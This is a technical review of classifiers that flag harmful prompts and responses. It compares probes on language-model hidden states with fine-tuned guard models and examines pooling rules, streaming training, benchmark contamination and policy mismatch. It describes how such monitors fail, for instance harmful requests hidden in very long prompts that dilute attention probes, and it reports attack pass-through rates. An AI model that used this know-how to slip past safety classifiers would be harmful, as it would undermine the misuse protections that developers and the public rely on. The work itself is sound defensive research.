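A probe can read all of a model's layers instead of just one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the Anthropic team joined the hidden states from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector for each token and trained a linear probe on it. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of attacks got past this probe, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, such a probe would need only about 131,000 weights.

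A more compact method reduces each layer to a single score and then combines the scores. Sim and Park compared several ways of doing this. In the simplest, they trained a linear probe at each layer and a logistic regression on the probes' scores. This reached an AUROC of 0.954, against 0.941 for the best single layer. The gain was larger at low false-positive rates. At a 3% false-positive rate, Geometry-Lite, their more elaborate version, caught 64.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 56.4% for the best single layer.

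At each layer, Geometry-Lite measures how far a prompt lies on the safe or unsafe side in three ways: its distance to the average safe and average unsafe prompt, its distance to its nearest neighbours in each class, and the score of a linear probe. It summarises each measure's values across the layers in 13 numbers and feeds all 39 into a logistic regression. This gave an AUROC of 0.955, practically the same as simply combining the probes' scores. Sim and Park used the summaries so that they could remove some and see what the head had been using.

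| What the head uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position: which side of the boundary the prompt is on, how far and for how many layers | 0.954 |
| Movement towards the unsafe side between layers | 0.900 |
| Shape of the path, such as where it first crosses the boundary | 0.851 |
| All three | 0.955 |

The positions of the hidden states alone give a classifier almost all of its performance. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) instead emphasises the path they take through the layers. Its method learns a direction for harm at each layer and takes the cosine between that direction and the last token's hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine for harmful prompts stays near zero for about eight layers, rises steadily through the middle ones and ends at 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts, it stays flat or fluctuates around zero. The same pattern appears in three other model families. Sim and Park's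 result suggests that a classifier gains almost nothing by measuring this rise, because a prompt whose cosine has risen is also far from the boundary in many of the later layers.

The tests also give a reason to keep the crudest of the three measurements, distance to the class averages. It was the weakest on the full test set, with an AUROC of 0.883. But when the classifiers were trained on six benchmarks and tested on a seventh, it was the best on the hardest benchmarks, at 0.837 against 0.825 for the linear probes. The linear probes had fitted the training benchmarks more closely, and much of the extra separation this gave them disappeared on new data.

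Engineers can also choose what to read inside a layer. Each layer computes two updates, one from attention, which moves information between tokens, and one from a small network (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The model adds both to a running total, called the hidden state. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on the separate updates often worked better than probes on the hidden state. For chemical weapons, probes on the MLP updates did better by 7 to 12 points of log-space AUROC, which emphasizes low false-positive rates. For biological weapons, the gains were 1.5 to 3.6 points, and attention updates were best in two of the three models. The best choice varied with the topic and the model, so developers would need to test this on their own data.

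Hidden states from every layer are much harder to store and reuse than text embeddings. The Anthropic team found that moving the states in and out of storage took far longer than recomputing them, so the team recomputed them during training and tried several probes at once on each batch.

### Pooling the tokens

A linear probe can give each token t a score, sₜ = w · hₜ + b, which is positive if the probe classifies the token's hidden state as harmful. A pooling rule then combines the scores into one verdict, and the simplest rule is to take their mean. Because the probe is linear, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the hidden states and scoring the result, so an engineer can train on a single vector per text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores instead, because individual token scores can then be displayed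 as a heat map over the text.

The mean token score can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. If 20 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score +4 and the rest score −1, the mean is (80 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.9, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

If every token in a harmful passage scores +4, taking the highest single-token score catches the harm. But this rule also flags a harmless prompt in which one token scores +4, perhaps the name of a toxin in a student's question. The maximum of rolling means handles both cases by averaging every window of, say, ten consecutive tokens and taking the highest average. The harmful passage fills a whole window, so the result is still +4. In the harmless prompt, a window with one token at +4 and nine at −1 averages (4 − 9) / 10 = −0.5, so the probe lets the prompt through.

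Cunningham and colleagues use an exponential moving average, or EMA, which keeps a running score and takes its highest value:

eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) eₜ₋₁

With an exponential moving average, the operator only has to store one number between tokens. The probe is trained with mean pooling and switched to the moving average when it is used. The chosen α of 0.5 worked best in preliminary experiments but gives little protection against stray tokens. If the running score is −1, a single token scoring +4 raises it to +1.5. The probe's moving average uses probabilities rather than raw scores, but the stray token pushes it past the midpoint either way. With an α of 0.1, the running raw score would only reach −0.5, the same as with a ten-token window.

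Softmax pooling takes a weighted average of the token scores, where each token's weight is proportional to exp(sₜ/φ) and the weights add up to 1. The result approaches the maximum score as φ shrinks and the mean as φ grows. The table shows the result of each rule for the example, for the same 20 tokens in a text of 100,000 tokens, and for the harmless prompt with one stray token.

| Pooling rule | 20 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 20 harmful tokens in 100,000 | One stray token in 1,000 |
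|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Highest single token | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Maximum of ten-token means | +4.0 | +4.0 | −0.5 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | +2.8 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

An attention probe learns the weights separately from the scores. It has one vector, q, that decides how much each token counts, and another, v, that decides which way it counts:

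score = Σ aₜ (v · hₜ), with aₜ proportional to exp(q · hₜ)

The weights again add up to 1. Since q and v are separate, the probe can give a large weight to a token that suggests the request is innocent, which softmax pooling can't do.

A classifier can also skip pooling and read only the last token's vector. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that each token's vector in a chatbot draws on all the tokens before it, so the last one can summarize the text. But the model computes that vector to predict the next token, and it may contain little information about harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried a suffix probe. They appended a question asking whether the text contains harmful biological information and read the hidden state at the end of the question, where the model needs information about harm to answer. This did about as well as the moving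 average, and both did better than the mean. The suffix requires extra computation, though, because the chatbot would not otherwise process the question.

Last-token probes can also give unstable scores while a response is still being written, because the last token keeps changing. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes that took the mean or the maximum gave stable scores as the text grew, but last-token probes did not.

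The best pooling rule depends on how harm is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on high-stakes conversations of up to about 4,000 tokens. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and the last token consistently did poorly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means did well only on a set of medical dialogues. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes usually depends on all of it, but that a few specific words may be enough to tell in the medical dialogues. On a task unrelated to safety, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* reports that the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

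### Very long prompts

Softmax weighting fails on long inputs because the small weights on harmless tokens add up. In the example with 100,000 tokens, the 99,980 harmless ones together outweigh the 20 harmful ones. Attention probes can fail in the same way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained one on short prompts, and it missed 88% of cyberattack requests hidden in very long ones.

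Their first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with a maximum. A small network first converts each hidden state hₜ into a vector yₜ. Several heads, each with its own vector vₖ, then pick their highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

score = Σₖ maxₜ (vₖ · yₜ)

Harmless text around the request can't dilute the score, however long it is, but it can cause false alarms because each additional token is another chance for a mistakenly high score. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored high enough to trigger a flag, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 1% chance of a false alarm. The long prompts in this study averaged more than 900,000 tokens, which would make a false alarm almost certain.

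The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines attention with rolling means. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

score = max over windows of [Σ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ], with both sums over the ten tokens in the window

The probe weighs each token only against its neighbours, so distant text has no effect on that token's weight. A stray token usually has to outweigh nine others to dominate its window, though it still could if the probe gave it almost all the attention. The team could train this probe on short prompts alone, whereas training an attention probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The gap in error between the best design and a mean-pooled linear probe was also over 13 times the typical gain from choosing the best of 100 random starting points.

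### Training for text that is still being generated

A probe that monitors a response as the chatbot writes it must produce a score at every token, so that the system can stop the response as soon as it turns harmful. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and an exchange labelled "harmful" may open with several harmless paragraphs.

A probe trained in the obvious way, with every token given its exchange's label, is penalised for correctly calling a harmless opening harmless when the exchange later turns harmful. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a token's loss is −ln p if its label is "harmful" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "harmless", where p is the predicted probability of harm. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. For each token in that paragraph, the two losses add up to −ln p − ln(1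 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the probe's prediction for the harmless paragraph towards 0.5.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two changes that fix this. The first is to average each token's score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

This keeps one stray token from deciding the outcome. The second change is to weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is:

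loss = Σ wₜ × (cross-entropy at position t), with wₜ proportional to exp(z̄ₜ/τ)

The weights add up to 1 over the exchange, and the team set τ to 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has 1,000 positions, and the smoothed score is −4 for the first 980 and +4 for the last 20. The first 980 get less than 2% of the total weight, compared with 98% if all positions counted equally. The probe is therefore barely penalised for scoring the opening as harmless, as long as it scores the harmful part as harmful.

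In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalize false alarms. If one position scores +4 and the other 999 score −4, the first gets 75% of the weight, and training strongly lowers its score. This suits the system because one flag is enough to block the rest of a response. The formula resembles the softmax pooling that McKenzie and colleagues use to combine scores into one verdict. The Anthropic team instead uses the weights to combine losses, so its probe still gives a separate verdict at every token.

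The team tested each change by leaving it out. They set every probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and counted how many of the 7,000 recorded attacks got through. Probes with neither change did worst, either change alone helped, and both together did best. Windows of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. The team also tried training on the highest score so far, which seems closer to how the system is used, but this did worse. Only the highest-scoring position then affects training, which can make it hard for the probe to learn. These comparisons use a fixed set of attacks, so they don't show how well each version would resist people trying to defeat it.

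When running the probe, the team replaces the 16-token window with a moving average, again to avoid storing past scores. They trained the probe on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that adding more didn't improve it.

He and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, argue that a classifier trained with this loss still relies too much on a few suspicious words. Experts in chemistry and biology use many of the same terms as people seeking weapons, and false alarms persisted despite plenty of harmless scientific text in the training data. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so the evidence must come from more than one place. They also penalize wide variation in the scores of suspicious windows within a harmless exchange.

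The first idea has a flaw because the windows overlap. One extreme token raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it, so those windows can make up the entire top eight. For an isolated spike, averaging the top eight scores gives the same result as taking the highest score.

The method improved detection of chemical-weapons requests, possibly because it trains on eight windows at once. Log-space AUROC rose from 73.5 to 76.2 on Qwen3 and from 76.4 to 78.1 on Gemma 2. On Llama 3.1 it rose from 78.9 to 81.7, but results on that model varied by almost that much between training runs. Most of the gain came from the top-eight average, and the penalty added less than a point. Also applying the penalty to harmful exchanges lowered the scores, probably because real harm can be spread over several separate passages.

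### How complicated a head to use

A linear probe weights each number in the hidden state separately and adds up the results, so it can't represent a rule such as "a prompt is harmful if it has exactly one of these two features". An MLP can, but it is harder to interpret and uses the same amount of computation for every prompt.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose truncated polynomial classifiers as a middle way. They average the hidden states of a prompt into one vector z and start from an ordinary linear probe. Then they add terms that multiply pairs of numbers in z, then triples, and so on up to groups of five. With 4,096 numbers there are 16.8 million weights for the pairs alone, so the researchers use a compressed form:

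score = b + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5, and r runs from 1 to 64. Each u is a direction in the space of hidden states, and λ sets how much it counts. Squaring u · z includes the product of every pair of numbers in z, so 64 directions can replace the full table. Each added degree then needs about 262,000 weights.

Oldfield and colleagues train the degrees one at a time. They fit the linear probe, freeze it, fit the squared terms on top, freeze those, and continue. Each stage is therefore a working classifier. For each prompt, the head first computes the linear score and converts it to a probability. If the probability is clearly high or low, for example above 0.8 or below 0.2, the head stops. Otherwise it adds the next set of terms and checks again. On Gemma 3 27B, this was often about as accurate as always using all the terms, and the average prompt used only slightly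 more weights than a linear probe has.

The next table gives F1 on the test set of WildGuardMix, the collection of prompts developed for the WildGuard model. The polynomial here uses all five degrees.

| Head | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Pairs of numbers only | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| MLP | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
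| Polynomial | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points and the MLP by less than one point. The gains were larger for particular kinds of harm, up to 10% over the linear probe on some models. The more complicated heads looked better on the validation set, which Oldfield and colleagues had split off from the training data. On Qwen3, the polynomial led the linear probe by almost two points on the validation set and by almost nothing on the test set. Much of what the additional terms learn seems specific to the training data.

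Complicated heads may also need more training examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that a mean-pooled linear probe did best when training data was scarce, and that attention and softmax probes needed a minimum amount of data before they outperformed it. Oldfield and colleagues did not test their method on small training sets, but they expect it would need stronger safeguards against overfitting.

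Stopping early also saves little computation relative to what the chatbot uses. The head runs once per prompt, on the averaged vector, and even the full polynomial has only about a million weights, while the chatbot applies billions of weights to every token.

The polynomial's other advantage is that an engineer can see exactly how much each pair of numbers contributed to a decision. For a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the score up to the squared terms was 18.11, and the most influential pairs added 0.005 each. Because even the largest contributions were so small, the breakdown does little to explain why the classifier flagged the prompt.

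## Accuracy against published guard models

Several papers report that a head on a frozen model is more accurate than a fine-tuned guard model. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made an unusually careful comparison in *LLM Safety From Within*. They trained a head called SIREN on the hidden states of four general-purpose language models and compared it with guard models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same four, so neither side started from a better model. SIREN had the higher average score in every pair. But SIREN and the guard models were trained on very different data, which probably explains much of the gap.

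### How SIREN works

SIREN reads every layer of a model but uses only some of the numbers in each. It first averages each layer's vectors over the tokens of a text. Jiao and colleagues then fit a linear probe to each layer by minimising

loss = (average cross-entropy) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where wⱼ is the probe's weight on the j-th number in the vector. The second term is called an L1 penalty. It grows with the size of every weight, so training keeps a weight well above zero only if the improvement in predictions outweighs the penalty. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

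Jiao and colleagues call the numbers with the largest weights "safety neurons". They divide the size of each weight by the layer's total, then keep the largest until their shares add up to more than a threshold η. If five neurons have shares of 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three. In Llama 3.2 1B, a threshold of 0.6 kept 571 of 32,706 neurons, and SIREN averaged 84.0 on the benchmarks described below. A threshold of 0.9 kept 4,214 neurons and gave 85.8, while a threshold of 1 gave 85.7, so selection makes the head much smaller but barely improves its accuracy.

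The layers also get weights, which depend on how well their probes did:

α = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

Here f is the F1 of a layer's probe on validation data, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest F1 of any layer. If the F1 scores range from 70 to 79, a layer that scored 76 gets a weight of 0.67, and the layer that scored 70 gets a weight of zero, so it isn't used.

SIREN multiplies the selected neurons' activations by their layers' weights and joins them into one vector, which an MLP with two or three hidden layers uses to classify the text. For Qwen3-4B, the trainable part has 14 million parameters and took six hours to train on an A100. Weighting the layers in advance raised the average score by 1.3 points on both models tested, although in principle the MLP could learn to rescale its inputs itself. Nearly half of that gain came from one of the seven benchmarks, OpenAI Moderation.

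### Four matched pairs

The benchmarks contain prompts, chatbot responses or both, and the score is macro F1. On Llama 3.2 1B, SIREN averaged 85.7 and Llama Guard 3 averaged 70.7. On Qwen3-0.6B, SIREN averaged 85.6 and Qwen3Guard averaged 81.7. The table shows the two larger pairs.

| Benchmark | SIREN on Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard 4B | SIREN on Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 72.2 |
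| OpenAI Moderation | 91.2 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 85.3 |
| Aegis | 82.9 | 78.2 | 82.9 | 67.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.3 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 93.2 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 86.2 |
| BeaverTails | 84.3 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 86.7 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN beat Llama Guard 3 on every benchmark at both sizes. It lost to Qwen3Guard by 0.4 to 2.6 points on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, also at both sizes.

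More than half of SIREN's lead over the 4-billion-weight Qwen3Guard comes from OpenAI Moderation. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.7. Differences of this size are not much larger than the noise. Jiao and colleagues used a single random seed for all their experiments. Their laboratory's code page, CSSLab's *SIREN*, also lists slightly different results for Qwen3-0.6B, with an average of 85.3 instead of 85.6 and an OpenAI Moderation score of 90.0 instead of 91.3. Macro F1 measures performance at only one threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how many harmful texts SIREN would catch at a false-positive rate of 1% or less.

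### Reasoning traces

Many newer chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain harmful instructions. The Qwen team built a test for this, called Think, by giving BeaverTails prompts to several reasoning models and labelling the resulting traces by hand. SIREN was not trained on reasoning traces, but it beat the matching guard models on traces from all three families of reasoning model. For the 8-billion-parameter pair, its F1 was 11.2 points higher on average. The smallest Llama Guard 3 did no better than chance, while SIREN on the same underlying model still worked well.

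This is better evidence for SIREN than most of the results in the main table. The Qwen team labelled Think, so its labels should favour Qwen3Guard if they favour any model. However, SIREN's training data included 27,186 examples from BeaverTails, which contain the kinds of prompts that produced the traces.

Jiao and colleagues also ran SIREN on traces token by token, averaging the hidden states up to each point. They compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version of Qwen3Guard with an extra head for monitoring text as a chatbot writes it. SIREN flagged more of the harmful traces by the end of the harmful passage and at every later point up to 256 tokens after it. This test counts only harmful traces, so the comparison also needs a count of each model's false alarms on harmless reasoning.

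### Who trained on the benchmarks

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on 236,528 examples from the same seven datasets they used for testing, but they used the guard models as released, without further training. SIREN's training data therefore included thousands of examples of what each benchmark's annotators call harmful, in the same style as the test texts.

Qwen3Guard probably had far less of this preparation for the benchmarks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the guard's 1.19 million training examples without naming any benchmark's training split. The team collected example prompts for each category in its own harm policy and had language models write more. Some came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat "make" as a sign of harm. The team generated harmful responses with models that had no safety training, because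 chatbots with such training rarely write them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. The report doesn't list the sources of the original prompts or of the human-labelled examples, so some overlap with the benchmarks is possible.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* compares three kinds of head on the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B, each trained once on ToxicChat's own training set and once on the larger WildGuardMix. Both versions were tested on ToxicChat, which gives some idea of how much training on a benchmark's own data helps.

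| Head | F1 after training on ToxicChat | F1 after training on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling over tokens and layers | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Learned weights for tokens and layers | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head attention, 35 million parameters | 84.5 | 72.9 |

The model, the heads and the test are the same in both columns, yet the scores differ by 12 to 20 points. WildGuard scored 70.8 in earlier published results. All three heads beat that score in one column, the largest head by about 14 points. In the other column, the largest head leads by only 2 points and the other two trail. The paper warns that such comparisons across datasets are not controlled. The gap between columns will vary with the benchmark, but here it is much larger than SIREN's 3.3-point lead over Qwen3Guard.

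SIREN's 12.9-point lead over Qwen3Guard on OpenAI Moderation is not a fair measure of the two designs, because SIREN was trained on much of that benchmark. OpenAI published it as a test set of 1,680 texts, and SIREN's training data contains 1,344 of them, exactly 80%. Jiao and colleagues may have tested SIREN on the remaining 336, which come from the same source and annotators as the training texts, or on all 1,680, most of which were in its training data.

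SIREN had similar precision and recall on every benchmark, while the guards varied a lot. The smallest Qwen3Guard, for example, caught 95% of harmful texts in SafeRLHF but only 63% in Aegis. The training data may also explain this difference, since a classifier trained on labels from all seven benchmarks would be expected to match each of them fairly well, whatever concept the underlying model had learned. This explanation is simpler than the one Jiao and colleagues suggest, which is that general-purpose models have absorbed a universal concept of harmfulness, without the biases that safety fine-tuning can add.

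One experiment in the SIREN paper supports this reading. It used the same labelled data but trained SIREN's head on the hidden states of the guard models instead of the general-purpose ones.

| Model family | Guard's own verdicts | SIREN's head on the guard | SIREN's head on the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 83.4 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 87.1 | 86.3 |

Llama Guard 3 gained ten points from a new head with its own weights unchanged, so most of its deficit didn't come from a lack of information in its hidden states. The new head was trained on the benchmarks' labels and could combine layers that the guard's own output never uses directly, and the experiment can't separate these two advantages. With the same head and labels, the fine-tuned models scored 0.9 and 0.8 points higher than the general-purpose ones. These differences are too small to conclude much from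 a single seed, but they give no sign that fine-tuning a guard damages the representation.

### When two harm policies disagree

A guard model that applies its own harm policy perfectly can still score badly on a benchmark that uses a different policy. Suppose a benchmark labels 400 of its 1,000 texts harmful. A guard flags all 400, plus 100 that the benchmark allows but the guard's policy prohibits, perhaps because they spread political falsehoods. With 400 of its 500 flags correct, the guard has 80% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 88.9. If its policy also permits 100 of the texts that the benchmark labels harmful, only 300 of its 400 flags are correct, and its F1 falls to 75.

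Researchers can measure this effect in Qwen3Guard without changing any weights, because the operator can count texts labeled "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version on prompts.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 69.5 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.3 | 80.7 |
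| Aegis | 90.8 | 76.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.8 | 82.1 |

Moving the boundary changes the score by 12 to 15 points on three of these benchmarks, and the better choice varies among them. Aegis has a strict policy, while ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation are more permissive. WildGuard, which has only one mode, shows the same pattern, with 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation. The Qwen team found more disagreement over prompts than over responses. They suggest that some benchmarks classify a borderline prompt as acceptable because the chatbot is expected to answer it safely, whereas others classify it as one to block at the start.

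SIREN's comparison gives one score per benchmark for Qwen3Guard, although the score depends on whether the model runs in strict or loose mode. With the 63% recall reported on Aegis, Qwen3Guard's F1 can't exceed 77.3 even if every flag is correct. Its developers report an F1 of 90.8 on Aegis for the smallest Qwen3Guard in strict mode, so Jiao and colleagues must have used loose mode there or tested on different texts. If they used loose mode, strict mode would have done much better on a benchmark that SIREN won.

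Qwen3Guard's developers also gave their model an advantage by using the better of its two modes for each benchmark when they averaged its scores. The 4-billion-weight version averaged 89.3 on prompts this way. With either mode used throughout, it would have averaged about 86, below the 87.0 they report for PolyGuard. An operator can't switch modes after seeing the answers, but can choose one in advance by trying both on a few hundred labelled examples.

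Whether SIREN's advantage is unfair therefore depends on what the comparison is for. The comparison is badly confounded as a test of whether frozen or fine-tuned representations are better. But a company with its own harm policy and thousands of texts labelled under it would be in much the same position as Jiao and colleagues, and a head trained on those labels may well beat an off-the-shelf guard, as LionGuard 2 did on Singlish. A company without labels can't train SIREN and must choose among guards whose policies are close to its own.

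### Other probes against older guards

Smaller comparisons are similarly uneven. After training on WildGuardMix, the three heads in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* scored an F1 of 82.8, 86.0 and 88.6 on that dataset's test set. Even the simplest head, which has only about 3,000 weights, outscored Llama Guard 3, which was not built for that dataset and scores 76.4 there in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. But WildGuard, which was fine-tuned on the same training set, scores 88.9. The largest head comes within half a point of it, and the other two trail by about three and six points.

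The probe in *Safety Beyond the Interface* scored below three guard models on BeaverTails, even though it was trained on that benchmark's training data. It scored 82.7, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard, 86.7 for MD-Judge and 89.9 for BeaverDam, another guard of the same size. On Aegis 2.0, the probe scored 83.5 and WildGuard 81.9. The guards' figures come from other papers, so the tests may not match exactly. The probe also uses only the last token at the last layer, which earlier experiments suggest is a poor choice, so a better design might have closed the gap on BeaverTails.

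The result on Aegis 2.0 also looks less impressive against newer guards. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives scores of 86.8 for NVIDIA's NemoGuard, 86.3 for PolyGuard and 86.1 for the largest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode.

### A benchmark that WildGuard nearly solves

A guard model wins clearly in one recent test. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a single direction in a model's hidden states that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The study covers 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion weights. For each prompt, it takes the highest value that each number in the hidden state reaches at any token. It then looks for the direction w that maximises

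U(w) = average of σ(w · (xᵢ − xⱼ))

over all pairs of a harmful prompt i and a harmless prompt j, where xᵢ and xⱼ are their vectors. This is a smooth version of AUROC, because each term is close to 1 when the harmful prompt scores well above the harmless one.

Llorente-Saguer fitted the direction on only 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The test used other prompts from these two datasets, plus three datasets not used in fitting. Two of the three contain harmful prompts, and the third, XSTest, contains harmless questions that sound dangerous.

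| Classifier | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Linear direction, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard, another probe | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.939 | 30.4% |

WildGuard's AUROC was at least 0.998 for every combination of harmful and harmless datasets. The linear direction's AUROC was only 0.016 lower on average, but at a 1% false-positive rate the direction missed about 20% of harmful prompts, compared with 0.4% for WildGuard. The direction did worst on HarmBench, one of the datasets not used to fit it. With Alpaca as the harmless set, it caught 59.6% of HarmBench's prompts, while WildGuard caught all of them.

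A large fine-tuned guard model can still be unreliable. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones came from Alpaca, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest. This drop is hard to predict from its AUROC of 0.939.

The guards had the advantage in this comparison. The linear direction was learned from 200 examples in a small model, while WildGuard is a much larger model trained on over 400 times as many examples. With the same small models, Llorente-Saguer raised the average TPR to 90.8% on the four chatbots tested by putting each prompt into the format the chatbot normally receives and reading the last token. Using a bigger model also helped. In the chat version of Qwen3.5 9B, a simpler direction, the difference between the average harmful and average harmless vectors, caught 89.3% of harmful prompts. These results come close to Llama Guard 3 but not to WildGuard.

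The test is also fairly easy, since the harmful prompts are mostly blunt requests in English. It has only 750 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate means seven or eight false alarms, and a handful of odd prompts could move the threshold and change the results at low false-positive rates. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so a program that checked only the final punctuation mark would have had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed this serious flaw by deleting the punctuation. WildGuard also did well on HarmBench and XSTest, neither of which has the full stops, so its lead is unlikely to come from such a shortcut.

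### Current guards

Many of these comparisons use Llama Guard 3 as a baseline, but it is no longer a strong one. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests it alongside newer guards on nine public benchmarks. The table shows the average F1 across these benchmarks, giving larger benchmarks more weight.

| Guard | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8 | 65.1 |
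| Llama Guard 4 12B | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 83.7 | 79.1 |
| REALGUARD 8B | 82.8 | 81.6 |

WildGuard, a 2024 model, beats Llama Guard 3 by 9 points on prompts and 13 on responses. Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 but does slightly worse. A head that beats only the two Llama Guard models could still be worse than most of the alternatives an operator can download.

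REALGUARD is a fine-tuned guard that reasons in hidden states instead of text. Liu and colleagues started from GuardReasoner, which writes an explanation before each verdict, and gradually replaced the explanation with hidden states. REALGUARD feeds its latest hidden state back in as its next input, up to six times, and then writes its labels. It averaged 84.9 across three tasks, the third being refusal recognition, compared with 84.5 for Qwen3Guard in loose mode. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model to give labels without any reasoning, its average was 2.1 points lower than REALGUARD's.

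REALGUARD shares some of SIREN's advantage, because its 127,544 training examples come from the training sets of WildGuardMix, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, which are also used as test benchmarks. On OpenAI Moderation, which is not in its training data, it scored 76.3, below Qwen3Guard 8B's 81.2 in loose mode. But REALGUARD had the highest score on SafeRLHF, another benchmark outside its training data, so training on data from the test benchmarks doesn't fully explain its results.

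The two papers don't establish whether SIREN or REALGUARD is more accurate. Liu and colleagues did not test any head on a frozen model, and Jiao and colleagues tested only two families of guard. Comparing the published scores is misleading because SIREN's are macro F1 and REALGUARD's are ordinary F1. When harmful texts are rare, macro F1 tends to be much higher, since half of it comes from recognising harmless texts, which is easy. On ToxicChat, for example, Llama Guard 3 has a macro F1 of 72.2 in SIREN's comparison and an F1 of 54.0 in REALGUARD's.

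The choice of metric doesn't explain every difference, though. On SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 scores 86.2 in SIREN's comparison and 44.9 in REALGUARD's. With an F1 of 44.9 on harmful texts, even a perfect score on harmless texts would give a macro F1 of only 72.5, so the two teams must have used different texts or labels under the same benchmark name.

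## Accuracy when both are trained on the same data

When a head on a frozen model and a fine-tuned guard are trained on the same labelled texts, they learn the same definition of harm, and neither sees more text like the test set than the other. SIREN was trained on such text, while Qwen3Guard probably wasn't. Any remaining gap in accuracy between classifiers trained on the same data should come from the models themselves and from how much of each one is trained. Anthropic has published two comparisons of this kind, and McKenzie and colleagues ran a third on a related task.

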